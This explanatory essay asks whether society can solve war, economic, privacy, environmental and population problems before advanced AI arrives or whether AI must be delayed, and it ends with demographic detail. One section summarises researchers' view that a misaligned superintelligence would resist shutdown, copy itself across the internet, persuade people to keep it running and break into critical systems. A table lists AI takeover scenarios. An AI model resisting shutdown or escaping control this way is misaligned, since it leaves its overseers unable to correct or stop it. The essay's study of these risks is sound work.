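# Can society be made ready for advanced AI in time, or must AI be delayed?

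## What is being asked, and what answers are on offer?

New technologies usually spread faster than laws, customs and institutions can adjust. A company can train and release an AI model within months, while a parliament may need years to pass a law about it, and courts may need longer still to settle what the law means. Advanced AI could therefore arrive while the world still has most of its current problems, which fall roughly into five groups: population (fast growth in some countries, ageing and decline in others), the environment, the economy, peace, and privacy. The question is whether societies can solve enough of these problems before advanced AI arrives and, if they can't, whether anyone should delay it until they have.

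The worry is older than AI. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann was thinking mostly of nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, so the outcome depends on how fast society adjusts: "Can we produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed?" *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), takes up that question. Nielsen writes that people have coped surprisingly well so far, and that he would probably leave the matter to later generations if superintelligent AI were not on the horizon. The prospect of such AI makes him less sure, because it could speed up the discovery of other dangerous technologies and could also be a threat itself.

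Sociologists call this mismatch cultural lag, a term from William Ogburn's *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn argued that machines and other material things change first, and the laws and habits that go with them follow after a period of poor fit. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring American workers in large numbers by the 1870s, but most states didn't pass laws to compensate them until the 1910s.

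In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston in England described a harder version of this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but can't yet see what it will do. By the time they can, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended trial and error, which meant keeping designs flexible, limiting the harm from mistakes, and letting innovation go no faster than people can learn from it.

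The ideas of lag and dilemma both fit technologies that do their damage gradually, giving a society time to suffer, learn and correct itself. Some of the dangers people fear from AI would leave no time for that, which is why so much of the argument is about what happens beforehand.

### The terms

Transformative AI, or "advanced AI" for short, is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition concerns only AI's effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability instead, as a system at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national security, use "superintelligence" in much the same way and add that AI researchers now anticipate it.

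These needn't arrive together. AI could transform the economy while still failing at some things that any competent adult can do, and AGI could exist for a while before daily life changed much. "Before AI arrives" may therefore refer to several dates, perhaps years apart, and a society could be ready for one of them but far from ready for another.

Readiness means the social conditions and institutions that make a safe and fair arrival likely. It comes in degrees, and no agreed test exists for it. Delay covers any deliberate step that makes advanced AI arrive later than it otherwise would, from a short pause to a long ban. Reform time is the number of years that people need to agree on a reform, carry it out, and see the problem respond. It is easy to count only the first part. A government might spend five years getting a higher pension age through parliament, phase it in over another fifteen,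 and wait a few more before the public finances improve. (The figures are invented, but the shape is common.)

If a society can fix a problem before advanced AI arrives, it can just carry out the reform. Otherwise, it has to delay AI, speed up the reform, or accept that AI will arrive with the problem unsolved.

### State risks, step risks and the lever

Waiting has dangers of its own, and people mostly think about them using a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that, if nobody deflects asteroids, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The yearly chance of nuclear war adds up in the same way. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the launch of the first superintelligence,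 and does not grow with the wait beforehand. Bostrom compares the transition to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

He then imagines a lever that speeds up all large-scale development while daily life runs at its usual pace. Pulling it might fit twenty years' worth of inventions, economic growth and political change into ten, but people would still get only ten years' worth of thinking, arguing and experimenting done. Should someone who wants to avoid an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) pull it?

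As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is 40 years off at the usual pace and 20 years off if the lever is pulled. State risks total 0.2% a year. The step to superintelligence would carry a 30% risk with no preparation, and each calendar year of preparation reduces that risk by half a percentage point.

| | Usual pace | Lever pulled |
|---|---|---|
| Years until superintelligence | 40 | 20 |
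| State risk over the whole wait | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Step risk on arrival | 10% | 20% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 16.9% | 23.1% |

The total risk is slightly less than the sum of the two risks, because a world that perishes while waiting never reaches the step. At the usual pace, the chance of surviving both is 0.998⁴⁰ × 0.90, or about 83.1%. Pulling the lever halves the exposure to state risk but also removes 20 years of preparation, and with these figures the lost preparation adds more risk than the shorter exposure removes. If the yearly state risk is 1%, pulling the lever gives the lower total risk, 34.6% compared with 39.8% at the usual pace. The total risk is the same at both speeds when the state risk is about 0.6% a year.

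So the case for speed holds only if state risk is high or preparation achieves little. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to put realistic figures on both. For state risks it uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. The total is about 0.002% a year. The paper guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, haste makes sense only if each year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of other risk, and state risks add far less.

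The conclusion depends almost entirely on the one-point guess, which nobody has measured. The guess is offered as very uncertain, but probably within a factor of ten of the true value. The gap is wide enough that, for state risks, waiting would still be better than haste even if the guess were off by that much. The more serious argument for speed in the same analysis concerns other step risks. Synthetic biology or nanotechnology might one day give many people the means of mass destruction, and people might get through that transition more safely with the help of a well-aligned superintelligence.

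Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of the present are low next to the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on his book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars and have found no sign of any civilisation around them, so something must make it extremely hard for a bare star to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not runaway AI, since an AI that took over its home planet and spread outwards would be just as visible. Unknown dangers that come before AI may then be much larger than they look. The argument loses its force if the hard part was the origin of life, and nobody knows whether it was.

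Economists have since modelled how the pace of technological progress affects the risk of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds that speeding up all technology equally tends to lower the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes societies rich sooner, and richer societies will give up more for safety. A 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

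That result doesn't settle the matter for AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, includes the point about transitions, that an acceleration which only brings a risky experiment forward leaves the total risk from such experiments unchanged. But if doing twice as many risky experiments in a year more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth makes transitions more dangerous, and there may be a speed beyond which going faster only adds risk. The 2024 version also makes an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures. Both the model and the lever speed up everything together, including safeguards, so they don't describe a government that subsidises AI while its treaties and safety agencies stand still.

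A step can also create a lasting state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did, which complicates the distinction. The 2022 analysis assumes that superintelligence would either cause the catastrophe or be aligned and powerful enough to end all further risk. If the world after superintelligence has its own risks each year, reaching it sooner is worth much less.

### Changing the order instead of the speed

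No government controls all technological development, but governments, companies and funders can push some technologies ahead of others. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before engineered pathogens.

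Sorting technologies into the two groups is difficult. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan wanted for the United States. Although the shield looks purely defensive, many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen concludes that people who use the idea need to keep re-examining their judgements, and he doubts whether the category is clear enough to be useful for long-run planning.

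### Four answers

One answer is to delay advanced AI until society is ready for it. Its supporters think that the important reforms will take longer than the time left, and that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to undo. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made an early appeal of this kind in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons had needed scarce materials and the resources of a large state, and he feared that the new technologies would need neither. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Current proposals range from short pauses to lasting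 prohibitions.

Joy's critics raised doubts that still apply. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused him of tunnel vision for leaving out how societies respond to a technology as it develops. The legal scholar John McGinnis wrote in 2010 that a ban on AGI would fail because the research has many harmless uses and is easy to hide.

People might also waste the extra time. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* breaks Bostrom's argument for this into steps. Society will prepare seriously only once it takes superintelligence seriously, and it will do that only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early starts from a lower level of technology, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time for serious preparation. When Bostrom published this in 2014, it was a reason to begin the research early. Now that the research effort is very large, the same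 premises suggest instead that a year of delay is worth more when advanced AI is visibly close than when it still seems remote.

A second camp would prepare as well as possible in the time there is. Its members may think delay is impossible, undesirable or too uncertain to plan around, so they take the arrival date more or less as given and look for reforms that can be completed before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues for starting broad preparations now. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring very rapid technological change, and with it a wider range of challenges and opportunities that people need to prepare for. It rejects the view that everything depends on alignment, with people either failing at it and losing control for good, or succeeding and having AI solve all the other problems.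 The weakness of preparing without delaying AI is that if the time left is short, only the quick reforms can be completed, and those may not be the ones that matter.

Other people would do both: slow AI down and use the time to repair institutions. This is differential development applied to society as a whole, and it answers the complaint about wasted time, provided the repairs actually happen. It is also the most politically demanding option, because campaigns for restraint and campaigns for reform compete for the same limited attention and goodwill, and can harm each other. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and he thinks a backlash was inevitable. By 2025–2026, he writes, AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions.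 Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, though he is also worried about the risks.

The remaining answer is to go fast and let AI help fix the problems. Bostrom gave a version of this answer in 2002, when he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other dangers. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* draws a similar conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and likens fast progress to driving quickly through a dangerous area. People alive today have another reason to favour speed, since many will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing starts from their interests, and Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes the paper's argument as a case for cautious acceleration.

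In reply to the 2002 argument, Nielsen says that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, in which case having it early would make things worse. He has nonetheless come to find it at least plausible that people will need such AI to build adequate defences, a prospect he calls unsettling. Going fast works only if AI good enough to help with the reforms arrives before AI dangerous enough to make them too late. Even then, some steps would still move at human speed. An AI system might draft a sound arms treaty in an afternoon, but rival governments would still have to trust it, sign it and keep it.

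## Why would the state of society matter when advanced AI arrives?

The state of society might not matter much if AI mainly speeds up science and technology. People would then do the good and bad things they were going to do anyway, only sooner, and nobody would need to prepare for anything in particular. Holden Karnofsky disagrees with this view but considers it a good starting point in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. Anyone who wants to prepare has to name something that AI could change permanently and that people can influence beforehand.

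In "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre suggests asking three questions about any danger. Would very capable AI make it possible, or possible on a new scale? Would anyone gain from it? Do institutions exist that would prevent it? If the answers are yes, yes and no, he sees a big problem. The first question is about technology, but the answers to the other two depend on the society into which AI arrives.

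### War and distrust

Distrust between powerful states leads most directly to danger, because each may fear that AI will give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever holds it could dominate everyone else. Nobody knows whether AI can give anyone such a lead, but a government may act on the fear alone. How much it fears a rival's lead depends on what it thinks the rival would do with it.

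One response is to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country races when its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country gives up some safety for speed, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Aguirre says that whenever somebody proposes caution, others object that a rival will rush ahead. Americans point to China, the Chinese point to the United States, and Europeans and Indians point to both. This objection would be much weaker if governments trusted or could check on each other.

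A government that expects to lose the AI race might attack its rival instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites two precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the cases are evidence both that people consider such attacks and that governments hold back.

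*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to destroy a rival's programme. Missiles could hit its data centres, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. The last point draws on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the variables that would shape a decision to go to war.

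The doubts would weaken if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status.

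War could also come from miscalculation. Spies can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is much harder to measure, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Each may then go to war expecting to win. AI might learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries rely on to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking. Even so, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

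Specialists disagree about what makes the development of AGI most dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI, when nobody is sure what the technology can do and states may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage blames rapid development, which leads developers to cut corners. If Kreps is right, delaying AI while states distrust one another could prolong the most dangerous period. Better relations would help on either view, because governments that talk to and inspect one another have less to guess about and less reason to hurry. There may still be time to improve relations, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

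### Work and political weight

Most households depend on somebody's wages. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply can cut off that income even while it makes the country richer. As a made-up example, suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of companies and property. AI then doubles national income to 200, but wages fall to 40. The country could afford to make everybody better off, yet people who live on wages are a third poorer unless they are given part of the other 160.

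Work gives people political power, because workers can strike, governments need their taxes, and armies need recruits. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies, and much of its administration from AI, has less reason to listen to people it no longer depends on. Aguirre expects AGI at the very least to make incomes far more unequal, too fast for society to adjust. He also thinks it would probably concentrate power in a few companies that do not answer to the public. Those companies have a strong incentive to build it, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and Aguirre writes that whoever automates labour could capture a significant fraction of that.

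Poverty is dangerous when advanced AI arrives because the public can lose control over the people who run AI, not because poverty makes AI systems misaligned. People with no income of their own and little leverage can't easily insist that a company slow down or that officials keep important decisions in human hands. Paying people out of AI profits is the obvious remedy, but people who live on those payments may oppose any slowdown that would cut them.

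Karnofsky is not convinced that governments should build a new safety net in advance. He doubts that technological unemployment will be as large a problem as many expect, and he sees no clear reason why reform should be easier now than after mass unemployment arrives. The argument from political weight partly answers him, because unemployment would make the need obvious but would also weaken the people who need help. They would still have their votes in a working democracy, so Karnofsky may well be right there, but waiting is much riskier where elections are weak or absent.

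### Privacy

Surveillance used to need many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 full-time staff for a country of some 16 million, and it still could not follow everyone all the time. AI removes most of that limit. The remaining limits are how much information about people exists and who may use it, and a society with weak privacy has lost both before advanced AI arrives. Aguirre asks readers to imagine being watched individually by something faster and cleverer than they are. He argues that safeguards built into commercial AI would not prevent this, because governments will surely get access to systems for surveillance and military use.

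The same records help with manipulation. Someone who knows a person's debts, fears and friends can tailor a message to them, and AI can do this for millions of people at once. A ruler could use the records to find opponents before they organised, and use tailored messages to win over many of the others. This would make it easier for a small group to take power and harder for the public to notice or object when AI policy goes wrong.

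Privacy can also make AI less safe. Countries that agree to limit AI will want to check that the others comply, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the risk of exposing sensitive information a central obstacle to many forms of checking. If every developer could keep its computing secret, nobody could enforce much of the agreement. So privacy reduces the danger when it protects ordinary people from whoever controls AI, but secrecy for AI developers probably increases it.

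### Environment and population

The links from the environment and population are much weaker. Neither a warmer climate nor a low birth rate makes AI harder to control. Aguirre lists twelve ways AGI could disrupt civilisation, and none starts from either problem. Any influence they have comes mostly through the other three.

A drought or failed harvest can push people across borders and set neighbouring states against each other. Governments may also compete for energy and minerals, and data centres add to the demand for electricity. Such disputes could increase the distrust that leads countries to race for advanced AI, but the effect weakens at each step. If environmental stress caused a tenth of the tension between two rival powers, and tension caused half of their haste over AI, then solving every environmental problem would remove only a twentieth of the haste. For the United States and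 China, whose rivalry has other causes, the share may be even smaller.

When a population ages, there are fewer workers for each pensioner, so the government has less money to support people who lose their jobs to AI. It also has more reason to want automation quickly, and will be reluctant to slow down a technology that could make up for the missing workers. But a shrinking workforce also leaves fewer people for AI to displace, so it is unclear whether ageing helps or hurts overall. In countries with young, fast-growing populations, large numbers of people will be looking for a first job just as AI takes over routine work that poorer countries sell abroad.

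Both problems may matter most because they use up a society's spare capacity. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as AI spreads through complex systems, and that AI's value will depend on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A government already struggling with floods and a pension deficit has less money and attention for the next AI failure. This is plausible, but a strained government copes badly with almost any problem, so the effect is hardly specific to AI.

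### What perfect alignment would leave unsolved

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a general case for taking social conditions seriously, arguing against people who want to race to build advanced AI. One argument for racing is that alignment researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even if this is true of alignment, a great deal of danger would remain.

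They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad morally, and they describe five ways AI could cause one. As they use the term, an AI can be aligned with its users as well as its makers.

| Risk | How it would happen | If AI were perfectly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | AI systems with goals at odds with human values seek power and resources, and disempower humanity | Gone |
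| Catastrophic misuse | A group or individual gains control of AGI and uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends | Remains, because the AI obeys them |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to keep a rival from getting AGI | Remains, because an obedient AI still makes the rival stronger |
| Accumulating breakdown | Rapid advances cause one disruption after another, until weakened social systems collapse beyond recovery | Remains |
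| Gradual takeover by aligned AI | Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions, until society no longer responds to human control | Remains, because each system does as its user asks |

Aligned AI might help people deal with the four remaining risks, but none of them depends on AI being misaligned. Alignment could even increase the risk of preventive war. Aguirre reasons that a country's AI threatens every rival if the country controls it, and everybody if it is out of control.

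The gradual takeover is the least familiar of the five. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions. She adopts it too, and its advice is repeatedly good. Eventually she only clicks "yes, go ahead". The same thing may be happening in ministries and armies, without any AI having disobeyed anyone.

The risks also don't end on the day AGI arrives. A safe first system might be followed by a more powerful one that is unsafe, or a government might prevent misuse for ten years and fail in the eleventh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the five risks rest on largely different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. But they don't say how likely each risk is, so someone who thinks misaligned AI accounts for nearly all the danger will still conclude that alignment would remove nearly all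 of it.

They use the list to build what they call the social risks and capacities argument. Many of the five risks have no purely technical solution. People also have to coordinate, restrain dangerous actors, ease political tensions, change some of their values and make social systems more resilient. Better machine learning alone will not keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, produce an agreement between China and the United States that gives the loser of a race less reason to start a war, or stop competition from shifting power from people to AI through a series of voluntary steps.

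Such responses take time, and nobody can speed them up at will. Laws and customs lag behind technology even without a race, and a democracy needs more time for the public to debate a law properly. A race takes that time away. It also encourages secrecy, because developers don't want competitors to copy their ideas, and the public cannot debate what it doesn't know about or hold anyone to account for it. Racing therefore adds to the danger even if it does speed up alignment research.

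Social change may not always have to be slow. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, governments that usually spend years on a law passed emergency measures within weeks, and a frightening AI incident might prompt a similarly fast response. But those measures mostly restricted movement and spent money, which governments can do on their own. Trust between rival countries did not grow as quickly, and relations between China and the United States got worse that year.

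The argument is a reason not to race to develop advanced AI, but it doesn't settle whether an ordinary pace of development would give society enough time or whether someone would have to impose a delay.

### Which problems have to come first

No society is likely to end war, poverty and pollution completely, so requiring AI to wait until all three are gone would amount to a permanent ban. Tracing how each condition affects the danger from AI gives a shorter list of requirements. A condition must be in place before advanced AI arrives if its absence could lead to an irreversible disaster. The absence of other conditions makes AI more dangerous, but the harm could still be repaired later. The remaining goods are worth having for their own sake.

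There is no standard sorting of this kind. Karnofsky comes close when he suggests finding the policies and norms likely to last through rapid technological change and improving those before AI arrives. His main worry is that people today may be unable to tell which policies will still do good in a very different world. The sorting here is also a judgement, and none of the five problems fits into one column, because each combines several conditions.

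| Problem | Needed before advanced AI | AI is more dangerous without it | Worth having for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Leading AI states that can agree on limits, check them and talk in a crisis | Less general distrust, and a calmer dispute over Taiwan | An end to wars that have no bearing on AI |
| Privacy | Checks that stop a small group from seizing lasting power with AI | Limits on collecting and using personal data | A private life |
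| Economy | Nothing, provided that people keep their political power | Income that does not depend on work, and public influence over AI companies | Less poverty and inequality |
| Environment | Nothing | Governments able to absorb shocks | A stable climate, clean air and other species |
| Population | Nothing | Public budgets with room for disruption | Security in old age, and schools and jobs for the young |

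The privacy row is the most debatable. A ruler with obedient AI and complete surveillance might never lose power, which is why checks on power are listed as needed before advanced AI arrives. Read strictly, this would require political reform in every leading AI state, including China, and could take generations. A weaker requirement is that no single group should get advanced AI so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can resist that group. This is easier to achieve, but it would leave people in authoritarian countries with little protection from their own governments.

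Placing the economy outside the first column also depends on people's votes still counting after AI has taken their jobs, so that they can vote for a safety net then. If automation and concentrated wealth weaken democracy first, people may lose the chance to repair the economy.

A problem can rank low in this sorting and still be important. Climate change, for example, will harm people whatever happens with AI, so governments should address it. Its low rank implies only that they have little reason to delay AI until they have done so.

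### Would a better society stop a misaligned superintelligence?

A misaligned superintelligence could probably defeat a peaceful country with fair incomes and excellent privacy laws as easily as a miserable one. Karnofsky concedes that the other issues on his list seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity. Rendall and colleagues explain that people could not simply switch such a system off, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They compare people trying to control it against its will to small children trying to control an adult.

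How much this counts against social reform depends on how likely misaligned AI is, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

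The objection is sound once such a system exists. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop it only before it reached superintelligence, and before that point the state of society matters a great deal. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of the alignment problem from a civilisation's competence to deal with it. Competence includes safety progress (the ability to develop more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger), and capability restraint (the ability to steer AI development or hold it back when safety requires it).

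Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model of Carlsmith's to show how these fit together. A developer's safety range is the range of AI capabilities it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

Suppose the range extends to level 10 and rises by two levels a year, while the frontier is at level 6 and rises by four. After two years both are at level 14, and from then on the developer is building AI that it can't handle safely. If a race doubles the speed of the frontier and safety research doesn't speed up, they meet after eight months. Good risk evaluation would show the crossing in advance, but that helps little unless someone can act on it. If the developer slows the frontier to two levels a year before they meet, the frontier never passes the range.

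Slowing frontier AI development takes coordination as well as technical skill. A company that is six months ahead of its competitors can spend about six months on safety before they catch up. If it stops developing AI, the others carry on. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, therefore focuses mainly on arrangements that cover many developers. Within a country, a government can refuse to let a company proceed until a neutral party has certified that its AI meets clear safety standards. Countries can use treaties, inspection bodies and export controls with one another, but there is no international equivalent of a national government. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and thinks the international problem is even harder.

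He makes a strong case for "building the brakes", his term for gaining the ability to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that restraint is necessary. A person can support this without believing that alignment will fail. He says bluntly that if opponents of restraint admit that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, they are planning to die in those scenarios.

This reply supports the importance of only some social conditions. Slowing or stopping AI development requires working relations between the leading AI states, competent regulators, and ways to inspect what developers are doing. Efforts to slow it would also work better if the public did not depend on fast AI progress for its income. General fairness is not required, since a harsh dictatorship could be very effective at slowing or stopping development.

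A society may also have the means to slow or stop AI development and fail to use them. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AGI would make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will work forever. Aguirre thinks the main thing missing is the political and social will to take control of AI development, and he expects it to come only when many more people realise what advanced AI would mean for them.

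Restraining AI development can also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI among a few people, or that cautious countries would unwisely cede an advantage to authoritarian ones. An authority strong enough to halt any AI project in the world could itself seize lasting power, so it would need checks from the beginning.

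## How fast can population and environmental problems be fixed?

Governments have worked on population and environmental problems for decades, so there is good evidence of how long they take to fix. Politicians can hurry to agree on a reform and carry it out, but then they have to wait for the problem to respond. This wait is often the longest stage, and it may depend on how long people live or how long a gas stays in the air.

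Dirty air is one of the quickest problems to fix, and it responds far faster than populations or the climate. Fine particles fall or wash out of the air within days or weeks, so the air gets cleaner almost as soon as people emit less. China's government announced a national plan against air pollution in 2013, and by 2021 the country's average concentration of fine particles had fallen by about 40%, according to the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute.

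### From too many people to too few

In the 1960s the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. There were famines, but not on that scale, because harvests grew faster than he expected. The fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at a given year's birth rates, also fell. The world average has gone from about five in the 1960s to about 2.3. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run, and more than half of all countries are now below that.

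World population growth has slowed but hasn't stopped. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) puts the world population at 8.25 billion in October 2025, based on UN figures, up 69 million from a year before. Annual growth was 0.8%, down from about 1.2% at the start of the 2000s. The United Nations (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

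In those countries the worry is now about ageing, with fewer workers to pay for each pensioner and eventually a much smaller population. China is the most extreme case. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) gives the UN's projection that its population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100. Women in Niger still have about six children each, and the UN expects the populations of Niger, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to at least double between 2024 and 2054. Their governments have to find school places and jobs for a young population while governments elsewhere are closing schools.

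The projected date of the population peak is uncertain. The UN now gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier, as ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* (2024) reports. The UN's projection for 2100 fell by 700 million people over the same decade. Forecasts of births can go wrong quickly, but forecasts of how many 40-year-olds there will be in 2050 are much more reliable, because those people are already alive.

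### Population momentum

A population can keep growing for decades after couples start having only enough children to replace themselves, because many of the people already alive are young and have yet to have children. Demographers call this population momentum.

Imagine a country where everyone has children at 30 and dies at 90. Couples have always had four children, so each generation is twice as large as the one before. The country has 4 million people under 30, 2 million aged 30 to 59, and 1 million aged 60 or over. Then couples suddenly start having two children instead of four.

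| Millions of people | Under 30 | 30–59 | 60–89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Two children per couple, after 30 years | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Two children per couple, after 60 years | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| One child per couple, after 30 years | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One child per couple, after 60 years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

In the first 30 years, the 4 million young people grow up and have 4 million children. The number of children stays the same, but the middle-aged group grows from 2 million to 4 million. After another 30 years, the oldest group also reaches 4 million. By then the population has grown by 71%, and all of that growth came after fertility had fallen to replacement level.

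With one child per couple, the population still rises for 30 years. It takes 60 years to get back to 7 million, and by then more than half the people are over 60. If couples then go back to having two children, the population keeps falling, to 4 million after another 30 years and 3 million after 60, because there are so few young people to become parents.

UN demographers attribute nearly four-fifths of the population growth they expect between 2024 and 2054 to momentum, so most of that growth would happen even if every country reached replacement fertility immediately.

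### Fast and slow falls in fertility

Fertility can fall very quickly. Max Roser of Our World in Data compared how long countries took to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three. Britain took 95 years, from 1815 to 1910, while Iran took ten, from 1986 to 1996.

Nobody planned the fall in British fertility. Couples had no modern contraceptives, and the state was hostile to the methods that existed. In 1877 it prosecuted Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a book about birth control. Fertility fell anyway as more children survived and schooling made them more expensive to raise.

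Iran's rulers dropped the country's family-planning programme after the 1979 revolution, but officials began to worry about schools and jobs when the 1986 census showed a population of nearly 50 million that was growing by almost 4% a year. In 1989 the government launched a new programme, which offered free contraception through a network of village clinics. A 1993 law withdrew some benefits from families when they had a fourth child. The programme wasn't the only reason fertility fell, since the decline had started before it began and girls were staying in school longer. Still, the government took only about three years to agree on a reform, and fertility was down to about two children per woman by 2000.

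Iran's population kept growing after fertility fell, from around 65 million in 2000 to around 90 million now. Some of the increase is due to immigration from Afghanistan, but most is due to population momentum. If fertility in Niger began falling today as fast as it did in Iran, it would reach replacement level in the early 2040s, but the population would probably still be growing in the second half of the century.

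A government that wants fast results may also use force. China's fertility rate fell by more than half in the 1970s, through a campaign that combined contraception with heavy official pressure. The one-child policy of 1980 brought forced abortions and sterilisations after most of the fall had already happened.

### Raising fertility again

Governments have had much less success raising birth rates than lowering them. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion trying to raise its birth rate since 2006, but its fertility rate fell from 1.13 that year to 0.72 in 2023, before rising to 0.75 in 2024. The rate might have fallen further without the spending, but the spending didn't solve the problem.

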